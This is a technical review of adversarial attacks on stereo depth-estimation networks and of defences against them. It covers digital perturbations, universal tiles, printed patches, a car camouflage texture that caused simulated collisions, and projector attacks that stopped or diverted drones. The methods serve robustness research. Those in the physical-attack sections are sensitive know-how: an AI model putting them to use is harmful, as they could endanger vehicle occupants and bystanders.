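Wong and colleagues tested transfer with PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet on their 40 validation pairs from KITTI 2015. They computed perturbations for one network, added them to the images and ran the other two networks on the result. With FGSM at ε = 0.02, perturbations made for PSMNet raised its D1 to 97.33%. Those made for DeepPruner raised it to 55.47% and those made for AANet to 53.55%, so an attacker with no access to PSMNet could still make more than half of its scored pixels wrong.

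The table gives D1 for I-FGSM at the same budget.

| Source of the perturbation | Error of PSMNet | Error of DeepPruner | Error of AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 3.27% | 1.15% | 1.33% |
| PSMNet | 100% | 13.74% | 8.46% |
| DeepPruner | 31.20% | 100% | 5.81% |
| AANet | 48.08% | 22.25% | about 87% |

I-FGSM does more damage than FGSM to the source network but less to the others. Wong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Over 40 steps, the perturbation adapts to details of the source network's response that other networks don't have. FGSM takes only one step, so its perturbation adapts less to those details.

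Perturbation size may also contribute. The I-FGSM perturbation for PSMNet was much smaller on average than FGSM's, and a smaller change may have less effect on a network it wasn't computed for. Scaling both perturbations to the same average size would separate the two explanations, but Wong and colleagues compared them only at the same maximum size.

### Resizing the images during the attack

Varying the data is a common remedy for overfitting, and the diverse-inputs method does this during the attack. At each step, with a probability of 50%, it shrinks the images and the current perturbation to 90–100% of their height and width, then pads them with zeros at random positions to restore the original size. The attacker computes the gradient on the resulting images. A perturbation that relies on its pixels aligning exactly with the source network's filters will fail on many of them, so the attack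 favours changes that work at several scales and positions.

The method comes from image classification, where a smaller picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog and the label stays the same. In stereo, the label is a disparity map, which has to undergo the same resizing and padding as the images. Its values also have to shrink with the image width. If φ stands for resizing and padding, and h and w are the factors for height and width, the new disparity map is

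ŷ = w · φ(y, h, w)

For example, if w = 0.9, an image 640 pixels wide shrinks to 576, and two matching points that were 20 pixels apart are now 18 apart. Without the factor w, a correct prediction of 18 would count as a 2-pixel error. Scaling the height doesn't change disparity, which is purely horizontal. Both images also need identical padding, because shifting one sideways would change every disparity, and shifting it up or down would put matching points on different rows.

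Diverse inputs made I-FGSM somewhat weaker against the source network, which Wong and colleagues attribute to gradient noise from random resizing, but consistently made it stronger against the other networks. Combining diverse inputs with momentum produced the best iterative attack. It was about as effective against the source network as momentum alone and transferred better. The added computation took about a second per stereo pair.

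### Why transfer is asymmetric

AANet was the network least affected by perturbations made for other networks, yet perturbations made for AANet did the most damage to the others. They raised DeepPruner's D1 to 22.25%, while DeepPruner's perturbations raised AANet's D1 to only 5.81%. AANet's general robustness explains some of this difference, since even the perturbations made for AANet left about 13% of its pixels correct. But AANet's perturbations also did more damage to PSMNet than DeepPruner's did, and more damage to DeepPruner than PSMNet's did. The target's robustness can't explain these differences, because each comparison is between perturbations applied to the same network.

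Wong and colleagues suggest that the type of convolution is responsible. AANet processes images and matching scores with two-dimensional convolutions. PSMNet and DeepPruner also use two-dimensional convolutions to extract features, so a perturbation that disrupts AANet's layers may also disrupt the similar layers in those networks. Perturbations made for PSMNet or DeepPruner are partly designed to disrupt three-dimensional convolutions, which AANet doesn't have.

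Wong and colleagues' supplementary experiments make this explanation doubtful, because it predicts that AANet's perturbations should transfer best. On KITTI 2012, PSMNet's generally did. With FGSM, PSMNet's perturbations damaged DeepPruner as much as DeepPruner's own. Wong and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for this result, that PSMNet's features are more general because they aren't specialised for explicit matching. The two experiments used the same architectures, but different images and different checkpoints of PSMNet and AANet. Either change may have altered the ranking, and three networks are too few to decide which architecture produces the most transferable attacks.

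On both datasets, FGSM perturbations made for PSMNet did more damage to AANet than those made for AANet. This can happen because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which may be poor for AANet at this perturbation size. Testing a network only with FGSM perturbations made from its own weights can therefore underestimate the damage an attacker without those weights could do. A robustness test that includes perturbations made for other networks would catch such cases.

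Wong and colleagues explain the transfer by noting that disparity is generic. A surface 1 m away has the same disparity whether it belongs to a cat or a tree, so all stereo networks learn the same relationship. This explains why the networks make similar predictions on clean images, but not why they make similar errors. All three networks had also trained on KITTI, and they may have learned the same ways of filling in areas without texture.

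### From one video frame to the next

A perturbation that works on another network may still fail a moment later, when the car has moved and the images have changed. Wong and colleagues tested this by computing FGSM perturbations for one stereo pair and adding them to the next pair in the same video. They used the smallest budget, ε = 0.002, because the perturbations tend to concentrate around edges and a stronger one might become visible once the edges had moved.

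The perturbation still caused wrong predictions in the next frame where it fell on similar structures, such as sky and some vegetation. It lost its effect where the motion was large or where objects disappeared or came into view. There was no ground truth for the second frame, so Wong and colleagues judged the results only by eye. They didn't expect a perturbation to keep its effect in a different scene.

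### One perturbation for a whole dataset

An attacker can avoid this problem by optimising the perturbation for many images at once. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced this idea for image classifiers. For a stereo network and a dataset of N image pairs, the attacker looks for the one pair of perturbations, v_L and v_R, that maximises the average loss

(1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(x_L⁽ⁿ⁾ + v_L, x_R⁽ⁿ⁾ + v_R), y⁽ⁿ⁾)

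while every value of v_L and v_R stays between −ε and ε. The perturbations have no index n because they are the same for all images. A change that raises the error on one street and lowers it on another contributes little to the average, so only changes that work on many images are worth part of the budget. Once the perturbation exists, using it requires only an addition, which is fast enough for live video.

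Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) applied this to PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*. They made one pass through about 47,000 KITTI stereo pairs, shrunk to 256 × 640 pixels. For each pair, they computed the gradient, limited its values to a small step size α, added the result to the perturbation and clipped the total to the budget. The largest step size they tried was 0.0008, so the perturbation at any pixel needs at least 25 image pairs to reach the largest budget of 0.02.

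Most of these pairs have no ground truth, so Berger and colleagues used the network's prediction on the clean images as y. They added Gaussian noise to these predictions to obtain a gradient for the first step. The computation took about 5.5 hours for AANet, 7 hours for DeepPruner and 12 hours for PSMNet on the same 2017 graphics card model that Wong and colleagues used.

They optimised a tile of 64 × 64 pixels for each view, rather than a full-size perturbation, and repeated it 40 times to cover the image. The gradient for the tile is the average over all 40 positions, so the same tile has to work on both the road at the bottom and the sky at the top. Full-size perturbations adapt to the typical layout of a street, and the one for PSMNet contained a visible road pattern.

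The 64-pixel tile's advantage appeared on images from FlyingThings3D, which contain no streets. Perturbations made for AANet on KITTI at ε = 0.02 gave AANet a D1 of 46.14% with the 64-pixel tile, 40.84% with a 128-pixel tile and 36.09% at full size. The order was the same on DeepPruner and PSMNet. On KITTI itself, the 128-pixel tile was very slightly better than the 64-pixel tile, and the 16- and 32-pixel tiles were the weakest.

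### How much damage the universal tile does

The table gives D1 on the KITTI 2015 validation images. The last column shows results for a tile made for AANet, without access to the other two networks.

| Network under attack | Clean images | Tile made for this network, ε = 0.005 | Tile made for this network, ε = 0.02 | Tile made for AANet, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.47% | 7.62% | 48.43% | 48.43% |
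| DeepPruner | 1.28% | 8.90% | 52.74% | 52.66% |
| PSMNet | 4.25% | 28.97% | 87.72% | 61.66% |

At ε = 0.002, the tiles had almost no effect. The abstract reports that error rose "from 1% to as much as 87%", but the two figures come from different networks. PSMNet, which reached 87%, started at 4.25%.

No tile did as much damage to its own network as I-FGSM, because a fixed pattern is weaker than the best perturbation for each image. However, the universal tile transferred much better. On DeepPruner, the tile made for AANet was as effective as the one made for DeepPruner, at almost 53%, while I-FGSM perturbations made for AANet reached only 22.25%. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a pattern that has to work on thousands of images, and at 40 positions in each, can exploit few details specific to one network. Diverse inputs have a similar effect. The tile may also be larger on average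 than the I-FGSM perturbations, which would also help it transfer.

The attack also carried over to FlyingThings3D, where the networks were different checkpoints trained on the synthetic Scene Flow collection. Tiles made on KITTI for the same architecture raised the EPE from 1.30 to 9.47 pixels on AANet, from 1.25 to 14.77 on DeepPruner and from 1.27 to 18.88 on PSMNet. Tiles made for a different architecture had a smaller but still substantial effect. The tile made for AANet raised the EPE to 6.86 pixels on PSMNet and 6.60 on DeepPruner, and the tile made for DeepPruner raised it to 4.49 on AANet. The FlyingThings3D results are stronger evidence of universality than the KITTI results, because the KITTI validation images show the same kind of street scene as the images used to make the tiles.

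Berger and colleagues found that tiles for AANet and PSMNet remained effective when made with only 21% of the KITTI pairs, or about 10,000. The tile for DeepPruner weakened sooner as the number of pairs fell.

A better optimisation method might produce stronger tiles. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, studied image-classifier attacks that take a fixed-size step after each small batch of images. If one batch has a derivative of 0.70 for some pixel and the next has −0.01, the two steps cancel, even though the first derivative is 70 times larger in magnitude. Adding the gradients of several batches before each step made the perturbations more effective on unseen images. Berger and colleagues update after every stereo pair, so similar cancellation can occur when both derivatives exceed the step size,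 though averaging over 40 tile positions should reduce it.

### What the networks have in common

The tiles caused the largest errors where the images give little information about depth. Berger and colleagues used a segmentation network to divide the KITTI images into classes and measured AANet's D1 for each. It was 58.52% on vegetation, but 16.82% on cars and 14.19% on trucks. Across all three networks and all tiles, buildings, vegetation, sky and road were the most vulnerable classes, while cars, people, poles and traffic signs were the least vulnerable. AANet's error was highest on the sky, at 72.96%, but the sky has so little ground truth that this figure is probably based on a few pixels near its edges. The shared weakness therefore seems to be mainly in how networks fill in areas with little texture. Errors on the road surface could still be serious for a car that relies on these networks.

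The attacked networks also made errors in the same direction, toward shorter distances. On clean images, the most common predicted disparity was about 2 pixels. With the tile made for AANet, it was about 50 pixels on all three networks, and PSMNet's predictions had a second peak at about 110. With KITTI's cameras and the reduced image width, 2 pixels correspond to about 100 m, 50 pixels to 4 m and 110 pixels to less than 2 m. Berger and colleagues suspect that the dataset causes this bias but didn't test this.

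The tile's repetition is another possible explanation, at least for PSMNet's second peak. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a pattern that repeats every s pixels makes matches at disparities d, d + s, d + 2s and so on look equally good. The universal tile repeats every 64 pixels. If the right tile resembles the left one shifted by 50 pixels, the two images will appear to match at a disparity of 50 and again at 114, close to the second peak. Comparing shifted copies of the two tiles would test this explanation.

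### Evidence from newer networks

PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet date from 2020 or earlier, before iterative networks such as RAFT-Stereo became common. Two studies from 2025 include newer designs, but both test patches, which cover only part of the scene. Xing and colleagues cut patches from the perturbations of Wong and colleagues and of Berger and colleagues and inserted them into KITTI images. On RAFT-Stereo, the EPE was 2.09 pixels with the first kind of patch and 3.58 with the second. On STTR, it was about 1.3 pixels with both. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since neither perturbation was designed as a patch. They also report low D1 values, but their version of D1 counts only pixels that appear much farther away than they are. The universal tiles mostly make things appear closer, so this version would leave out most of their effect.

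*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* tested transfer more systematically, across all 72 source-target pairs of nine networks, including PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and MonSter. When patches were optimised to maximise the disparity error, the target's D1 inside the patch stayed below 10% in all 72 pairs. Patches that attacked the feature extractor did slightly better, but D1 stayed below 10% in 61 pairs. Adding momentum or optimising for three networks at once did not meaningfully improve the results.

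These patches could take any colour, so a small perturbation budget can't explain why they failed. But each patch had to look the same in both images, as a printed poster would, whereas Wong et al. and Berger et al. could change the two views of a point independently. That freedom may account for much of the transfer they found. The patches also covered only about 9% of the image, so the surroundings could help the network recover. Neither study measures how well a faint perturbation across the whole image transfers to RAFT-Stereo or MonSter. All nine networks in the larger study had also trained on KITTI, so its results don't apply directly to zero-shot models, which may have less in common with the networks an attacker can download.

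## Attacks that could exist in the scene: surfaces, patches and light

An attacker who paints a perturbation on a surface in the street, such as a poster or a car body, is limited by photometric consistency, a constraint that did not apply to the faint whole-image perturbations. It means that a point on a matte surface that appears at column x in the left image appears with the same colour at column x − d in the right image, where d is the point's disparity. Paint can therefore lighten or darken the point only by the same amount in both images.

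### One perturbation for both cameras

The separate left and right perturbations that Wong and colleagues computed can break this rule. Suppose a point on a grey wall has a brightness of 0.50 in both images and a disparity of 40 pixels, so it appears at column 300 on the left and column 260 on the right. If following the gradients means brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one, a budget of 0.02 changes the values to 0.52 and 0.48. Matte paint can't produce this difference between the two cameras' images.

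Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021), in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, introduced an attack that rules out such changes, stereo-constrained PGD. It optimises a single perturbation map P and uses the true disparity d to copy it from one image to the other:

right image: x_R(u, v) + P(u, v)

left image: x_L(u, v) + P(u − d, v)

The attack makes the same change to each left pixel and its matching pixel in the right image. The point on the wall becomes 0.52 in both images or 0.48 in both, so the difference between them stays zero. The attack does not change points that only one camera sees, and Cheng and colleagues exclude those points from the score.

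The restriction greatly reduces the attacker's influence. The derivative of the loss with respect to P at a point is the sum of the derivatives for its two pixels. If those derivatives are 0.7 for the left pixel and −0.5 for the right, independent perturbations raise the loss by about 1.2ε, but a shared one raises it by only 0.2ε. A shared perturbation works best at points where the same change to both pixels raises the error.

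Cheng and colleagues attacked the published versions of PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo. GANet learns how to pass matching scores between neighbouring pixels, and LEAStereo's architecture came from an automatic search. They used the central 240 × 384 pixels of all 200 KITTI 2015 training pairs and ran the attack for 20 steps of size 0.01. Despite its name, the attack resembles I-FGSM more than PGD with a random start, because it starts from a perturbation of zero. The table gives the share of pixels with an error above 3 pixels, without the 5% condition of D1.

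| Network | Clean images | Shared perturbation, ε = 0.03 | Shared perturbation, ε = 0.06 | Independent perturbations, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16% | 54.80% | 83.68% | 89.91% |
| GANet | 0.10% | 29.94% | 68.70% | 79.11% |
| LEAStereo | 0.42% | 29.09% | 63.61% | 64.31% |

The clean errors are unusually low because the networks had trained on many of these images. At the same budget, the shared perturbation produced 38% to 61% as many wrong pixels as the independent ones. Doubling its budget made up most of the difference, and nearly all of it on LEAStereo. Many of the errors were moderate. At ε = 0.03, about 70% of GANet's pixels were wrong by more than 1 pixel, but its EPE was only 3.93 pixels, compared with 29.05 for PSMNet.

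In *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, the later conference version, Cheng, Wu and Healey take the attack's success as a sign that these networks may not have learned to match well. The correct match is still as good as before in raw brightness, so a method that compared only pixels would find no new evidence against it. They suspect that the attack makes the learned features of matching points less similar. This is most likely near depth edges and on slanted surfaces, where a point's surroundings differ between the two images. In the middle of a flat surface that faces the cameras, the surroundings change in the same way in both images, so the features should stay nearly equal, and the attack would have to make a wrong candidate look better instead.

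A painted attack must have the same colour in both images, but that isn't enough to make it practical. These perturbations cover every surface that both cameras see, including the road and the leaves of trees, and each fits only one stereo pair. To get closer to an attack that could be placed in a street, Cheng and colleagues restricted the perturbation to patches of 40 × 40 pixels on fairly flat surfaces in ten KITTI scenes and ran the attack for 100 iterations. A patch of this size covers less than 2% of even the cropped images. The attack still markedly raised GANet's error over the whole image, so the damage must have spread well beyond the patch. But Cheng and colleagues inserted the patches digitally and optimised them for each scene, and ten scenes are a small sample.

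### Patches made from simple patterns

An attacker can't adapt a printed patch to every image, and optimising a patch's pixels for many scenes at once produced patterns that rarely worked on other networks. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (June 2025) therefore presents a second kind of patch attack, PatchHunter, which searches about 44,000 combinations of nine visual attributes, such as shape, colour, texture and blur, instead of optimising individual pixels. A reinforcement-learning program proposes a combination, inserts the resulting patch into random KITTI pairs and receives the network's D1 inside the patch as its reward. The attack needs the network's outputs but not its weights or gradients.

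Most of the patterns that worked best against the nine networks had a repeated block, gaps in the surface and sharp edges. Repetition gives each point several equally good matches, and the gaps violate the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually have similar depths. The patches also disrupted three conventional matching algorithms that use no neural network, at least in the PatchHunter paper's examples. This suggests that they exploit a different weakness from faint perturbations. With a repeated pattern, the images no longer determine the match, so even a perfect feature extractor would have to rely on the surroundings.

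On KITTI images, D1 inside the patch was between 62% and 90%, depending on the network. (KITTI doesn't publish the true disparities of the test images used here, so the reference values must come from another source.) When each pattern was applied to the other eight networks, D1 exceeded 10% in all 72 combinations and 50% in about 60% of them. A pattern found by searching on PSMNet alone gave a D1 of 33% on Mocha-Stereo, a 2024 network. Searching on PSMNet and two other networks together raised this to 70%.

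The developers then placed patches 10 m ahead of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and drove towards them until they were 2 m away. CARLA supplies exact depth, so the errors are measured against real ground truth. Averaged over the approach, D1 was between 41% and 76% when the patch targeted the network under test. In separate simulated tests, D1 stayed above 20% at 8–10 m, with the patch turned by 45 degrees, and in heavy rain and fog.

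The researchers tested the patches with real cameras, using an unmanned ground vehicle with two industrial cameras 30 cm apart, and ran Mocha-Stereo and MonSter on the recordings. Two printed patches of roughly equal area, each about a metre across, stood side by side, one based on patterns and the other on pixel optimisation. The researchers had also built the optimised patch from a repeated block to give it a better chance. The table shows D1 inside each patch as the vehicle approached.

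| Distance | Pattern-based patch | Pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 90.7% | 44.3% |
| 4–6 m | 67.2% | 7.2% |
| 6–8 m | 37.3% | 3.9% |
| 8–10 m | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The pattern-based patch's effect also depended on the light. Its D1 was 70% in ordinary daylight, 43% in shadow and 41% in direct noon sun. The pixel-optimised patch's D1 stayed below 5% in both shadow and noon sun.

These results have limited relevance to road traffic because the distances are short. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 10 m in about 0.7 seconds and the last 4 m in less than 0.3, so a change in the depth map would come too late to affect braking much. The test is more relevant to slow vehicles, such as delivery robots or cars in a car park, where D1 was still 64%.

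The vehicle carried no range sensor, so the developers coloured in the patch areas on the recorded images, ran the same network on the edited images, and used its predictions as the reference. D1 therefore measures how much the pattern changes the network's own estimate, which is closer to a stability score than to an error against ground truth. It ignores everything outside the patch and doesn't distinguish between a patch that appears too close and one that appears too far away. A patch about a third of the default size had a higher D1 than the default, 71% compared with 60%. The developers think the smaller area may have inflated the score, since a few wrong pixels make up a larger share of a small patch.

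No driving software acted on the depth maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vehicle would have braked, swerved or carried on. A wrong depth estimate for a metre-wide board is also less dangerous than one for a car.

### A camouflage texture for a whole car

In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) attack the estimated depth of an entire vehicle. They optimise a fixed texture that covers the whole body, so some of it is visible from every direction. They argue that earlier stereo patches fail on real objects because their designers treated the right view as a shifted copy of the left. This is accurate for a flat board facing the cameras, but on a car the bonnet is closer than the windscreen and has a larger disparity, and each camera sees the sides at a slightly different angle.

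Their method therefore renders the car twice, once from each camera's position. A 3D object detector first finds the position, size and heading of a real vehicle in a KITTI stereo pair, and a renderer then draws a textured car model in the same place. A change to one spot on the car body appears in both images, at positions that follow from the car's shape. The renderer is differentiable, so the attacker can trace the loss back through it to the colours of the texture. During training, Zhao and colleagues also vary the lighting and add noise to imitate bad weather.

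They call their objective a merging attack. Earlier attacks on depth estimation tried to hide an object by pushing its depth towards infinity, which leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. The merging attack instead gives the car the depth of whatever surrounds it. The background next to the roof is usually far away, while the road next to the wheels is close, so the method divides the car into an upper and a lower part. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

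(average depth of upper part − average depth of its surroundings)² + (the same difference for the lower part)²

Two more terms favour smooth textures and printable colours. Because the loss compares only averages, it could reach zero with half of each part too close and the other half too far away. Zhao and colleagues therefore evaluate the attack with a stricter measure, the hiding error, which is the share of the car's pixels whose depth differs from the background beside them by more than a threshold. A low value means the car is well hidden.

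The table shows the results in CARLA for five networks, including AnyStereo, an iterative network from 2024. Zhao and colleagues placed the textured car at distances from 3 to 30 m and turned it in all directions. The last column gives the share of simulated drives in which a following car hit the textured one.

| Network | Hiding error, plain car | Hiding error, textured car | Collision rate, textured car |
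|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 63.1% | 5.8% | 74% |
| GANet | 64.1% | 6.9% | 69% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 78.6% | 8.2% | 62% |
| CREStereo | 67.7% | 7.1% | 70% |
| AnyStereo | 57.2% | 5.6% | 76% |

When Zhao and colleagues put two earlier kinds of patch on the simulated car, including one from Cheng and colleagues' method, the hiding error stayed between 41% and 61%, and the collision rate was at most 17%. Their own texture depended on correct rendering. When they used the left camera's viewpoint for both images, the merging loss had almost no effect, and the hiding error was 66.5%. Correct rendering with a standard hiding loss gave a hiding error of 41.1%, and correct rendering with the merging loss reduced it to 5.8%.

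A texture optimised for PSMNet also hid the car from other networks, with a hiding error of 8.7% on GANet and 12.8% on RAFT-Stereo. It transferred much better than pixel-optimised patches did under the same-colour condition. The texture covers a whole object instead of a flat rectangle, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also measure success differently. A variant intended to make the car appear closer and provoke sudden braking reduced the estimated depth on all five networks.

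The hiding error is hard to interpret in absolute terms because Zhao and colleagues give its threshold as 20 without a unit. If the unit is pixels of disparity, any car more than 20 m from KITTI's cameras would count as hidden, because its disparity would be below 20. If the unit is metres, a car 15 m in front of a wall would also count as hidden. The plain car's high values show that the measure usually registers an ordinary vehicle, so the drop is meaningful, but a value of 6% doesn't mean that 94% of the car has exactly the depth of the background.

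The figures also aren't fully consistent. On RAFT-Stereo, the hiding error fell by 70 percentage points, but Zhao and colleagues report that the depth changed at only 57% of the car's pixels. A pixel whose depth stays the same can blend in only if the depth estimate for the background next to it changes. That may have happened here, or their count may ignore small changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested a 3D-printed sedan at 1:30 scale, using two iPhones to take 300 stereo pairs at different times of day, viewing angles and distances. The hiding error was 40–56% for the plain model and 7–10% for the textured one. This shows that a printed texture can still work when real cameras photograph it in daylight.

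The test with a 1:30 model car is weaker evidence about full-size cars. The reported distances of 12 and 24 m are probably full-size equivalents, because a 1:30 sedan is about 15 cm long. At that scale, KITTI's 54 cm baseline would shrink to 1.8 cm, and two phones side by side can hardly have their lenses that close together. A larger baseline would change the disparities the networks receive. A full-size car also has glossy paint and large windows, whose reflections differ between the two cameras.

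### Projected light

Attacks that use light don't have to meet the same-colour condition, because a lamp can shine more strongly into one camera than into the other. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) used this in *DoubleStar* to create false obstacles in the depth estimate, and presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022.

The attack uses two projectors and has two forms. In the first, one projector's light appears brighter in the left image and the other's appears brighter in the right. A matching algorithm pairs similar features, so it may match the brightest spot on the left with the brightest spot on the right, although they come from different projectors. The offset between the two spots then produces a false disparity. For instance, if the projectors' true disparity is 20 pixels and the false match gives 80, a false obstacle appears at a quarter of the projectors' distance.

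The second form uses lens flare. When strong light reflects several times between the elements of a lens, it leaves a faint green spot in the image, on the opposite side of the centre from the light source. Each camera produces its own spot, and the algorithm may match the two as if they were one object in front of the cameras.

Faint gradient-based perturbations require control over every pixel in both images. The projectors are far less precise, but they change the two views independently in a real scene, without access to the camera. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can see neither the images nor the software.

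Zhou and colleagues first simulated the effect on drones with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. The physical tests used two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense D415, and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. The attack created false depth from up to 15 m away at night and up to 8 m by day, and the false obstacles appeared 0.5 to 16 m from the cameras. In one daytime test, projectors 7 m from the flying drone made it detect an obstacle at 0.5 m. Obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot on such drones, so a false obstacle stops the drone even if the pilot is flying it forward. They report that they could stop the drone suddenly or make it drift a long way off.

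This is the only physical attack here that changed the movement of a real machine. However, someone has to keep the light on a moving target, and daylight roughly halves the range. The PatchHunter paper describes the attack as reliable only in low light, which is hard to reconcile with the reported daytime results. The cameras and the drone ran the matching software their makers had installed, so the tests also don't show how a network such as RAFT-Stereo would respond.

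According to MSUToday (2022), Michigan State University's news site, lens hoods that block some of the light and an update to the obstacle-avoidance software could defeat the attack. The team was working with the drone's manufacturer on a defence, which Yan expected to be fairly easy once a manufacturer knows about the attack.

### Whether other sensors would catch the error

Wong and colleagues gave reasons to expect no harm outside the laboratory. Perturbations require computation and access to the network's weights, and autonomous vehicles generally carry range sensors as well as cameras, so a vehicle with a corrupted depth map could still get depth from another source. The point about range sensors also applies to physical attacks. A texture that confuses matching hardly changes where a laser pulse hits the car, so a laser scanner (LiDAR) should still measure the correct distance.

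The objection is weakest for small drones. Zhou and colleagues point out that LiDAR and radar are too bulky and expensive for most small drones, so manufacturers rely on stereo cameras. They also state that their attack bypassed sensor fusion, in which software combines readings from several sensors. This evidence comes from a real drone, but its significance depends on which other sensors could have detected that the space ahead was empty.

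The collision rates in the table above come from the closest test for cars, in which Zhao and colleagues connected the stereo networks to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. With a plain car ahead, the simulated vehicle slowed down, changed lanes and never collided. With the textured car ahead, the simulated vehicle often kept its speed and lane and hit the car from behind.

Zhao and colleagues write that the perception results passed through "decision-level fusion" before reaching the planning software. This suggests that the planner had more than one source of information, but they don't name the sensors. If LiDAR was among them, a collision rate of 62–76% would mean that the fusion gave too little weight to a correct measurement. If all the inputs came from cameras, the test doesn't address the objection. The experiment shows that a stereo error can cause a crash when nothing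 downstream corrects it, but not whether LiDAR would have prevented the crash.

The patch experiments don't settle the question either, since the test vehicle had no range sensor. PatchHunter's developers list combining stereo with LiDAR as a possible defence and note the extra cost. But LiDAR can be attacked too. Cosmos' *Warning* describes 2022 research into attacks on driverless cars that check camera images against LiDAR. One remedy it mentions is adding 3D cameras. Most of these are stereo cameras, so stereo and LiDAR would then back each other up.

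A second sensor helps only if the software has a good rule for disagreements. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle would be hard to fool with the camouflage texture, because LiDAR would still detect the hidden vehicle. But projected light could stop that car by creating a false obstacle that only the stereo cameras detect. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the false obstacle has no effect, but hiding the vehicle from the stereo cameras is enough to cause a collision.

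## Defences and the design of the matching step

To make a stereo network harder to mislead, developers have to weaken the perturbation before it affects the depth estimate, train the network on perturbed images, or change how the network compares the two views. Adding a second sensor doesn't make the network itself more robust.

### Filtering and averaging

Wong and colleagues tried to remove adversarial perturbations, which look like fine noise, with a Gaussian blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 pixels around it. The blur increased the errors on both perturbed and clean images. One likely reason is that blurring weakens the fine texture that distinguishes the correct match from its neighbours. Also, if a perturbation shifts a group of adjacent pixels in the same direction, averaging them leaves the shift in place. An attacker who expects the blur can include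 it in the gradient calculation, because averaging is differentiable.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Their method shifts the image by up to d whole pixels in each direction, extracts features from every shifted copy, moves the features back into alignment and averages them:

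averaged features = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x)))

Here gᵢ is the shift, φ the feature extractor, Aᵢ the realignment and N = (2d + 1)² the number of copies, which is 25 for d = 2. The features lie on a coarser grid than the pixels, so each shift changes which pixels contribute to which feature. After realignment, the scene looks much the same in every copy, but the effect of the perturbation should differ. If these effects are uncorrelated, averaging 25 copies reduces their typical size to a fifth. The method needs no retraining.

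The table shows EPE and D1 for PSMNet on KITTI images under PGD. The third column shows results for randomized smoothing, an older defence that combines predictions for many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

| Budget (ε) | No defence | Randomized smoothing | Shifted features, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.83 px, 39.24% | 2.69 px, 25.01% | 3.76 px, 28.44% |
| 0.005 | 63.97 px, 85.31% | 11.06 px, 69.85% | 17.98 px, 71.09% |
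| 0.01 | 131.66 px, 98.64% | 62.59 px, 95.09% | 44.77 px, 89.24% |
| 0.02 | 161.70 px, 99.99% | 149.00 px, 99.95% | 77.59 px, 96.14% |

The 71.9% improvement for stereo reported in the abstract is the reduction in EPE at ε = 0.005. Randomized smoothing reduced EPE more, by 83%, at that budget. Shifting the features worked better than smoothing at the two larger budgets and made the wrong disparities less extreme, but at least 89% of the pixels were still wrong, so the depth map remained unusable.

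Lao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and computes gradients through all the shifted copies, but they did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images for classification, and not in the stereo comparison. Under 100 steps of PGD, the defence raised a classifier's accuracy from 46.37% to 55.17%, and the informed attacker reduced it to 52.39%. Lao and colleagues argue that informed attacks are impractical because the memory needed for one 224 × 224 image grows from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. That would just fit on the 2017 graphics card that Wong and colleagues used, although a stereo pair would need more.

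In classification, randomized smoothing can provide a certified bound, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the predicted class. Lao and colleagues report only measured errors for stereo, and a useful certified bound would be hard to obtain at these budgets. The bound applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If an attacker changes each of the 983,040 colour values in a pair of 256 × 640 images by 0.02, the length is 0.02 × √983,040 ≈ 19.8. Even if the defender adds heavy noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noisy copies of the clean and perturbed pairs are centred 79 standard deviations apart and practically never overlap, so the proof cannot rule out any disparity. The defences described below have no certified bound on the disparity error either, so their results show only that particular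 attacks did limited damage.

### Training on perturbed images

Wong and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet for another 150 epochs on their 160 KITTI 2015 training pairs, using both the clean images and versions perturbed by FGSM. As a control, they fine-tuned each network on clean images alone.

They then attacked the networks at ε = 0.02 with either old perturbations, computed for the network before fine-tuning, or new ones, computed for the fine-tuned weights. The table gives D1 for two of the networks.

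| Network | Budget in training | Old perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | no fine-tuning | 97.33% | – |
| PSMNet | 0.002 | 27.03% | 23.74% |
| PSMNet | 0.02 | 2.74% | 13.84% |
| DeepPruner | no fine-tuning | 59.86% | – |
| DeepPruner | 0.002 | 17.99% | 13.01% |
| DeepPruner | 0.02 | 3.33% | 21.39% |

The new perturbations are the more relevant test, because an attacker with full access would compute perturbations from the current weights. After training at ε = 0.02, PSMNet's error was five times as high on the new perturbations as on the old ones. Wong and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the brightness patterns of large perturbations. DeepPruner withstood new perturbations at ε = 0.02 better after training with perturbations a tenth as large. Wong and colleagues suggest repeatedly computing small perturbations for the current network and training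 on them together with clean images.

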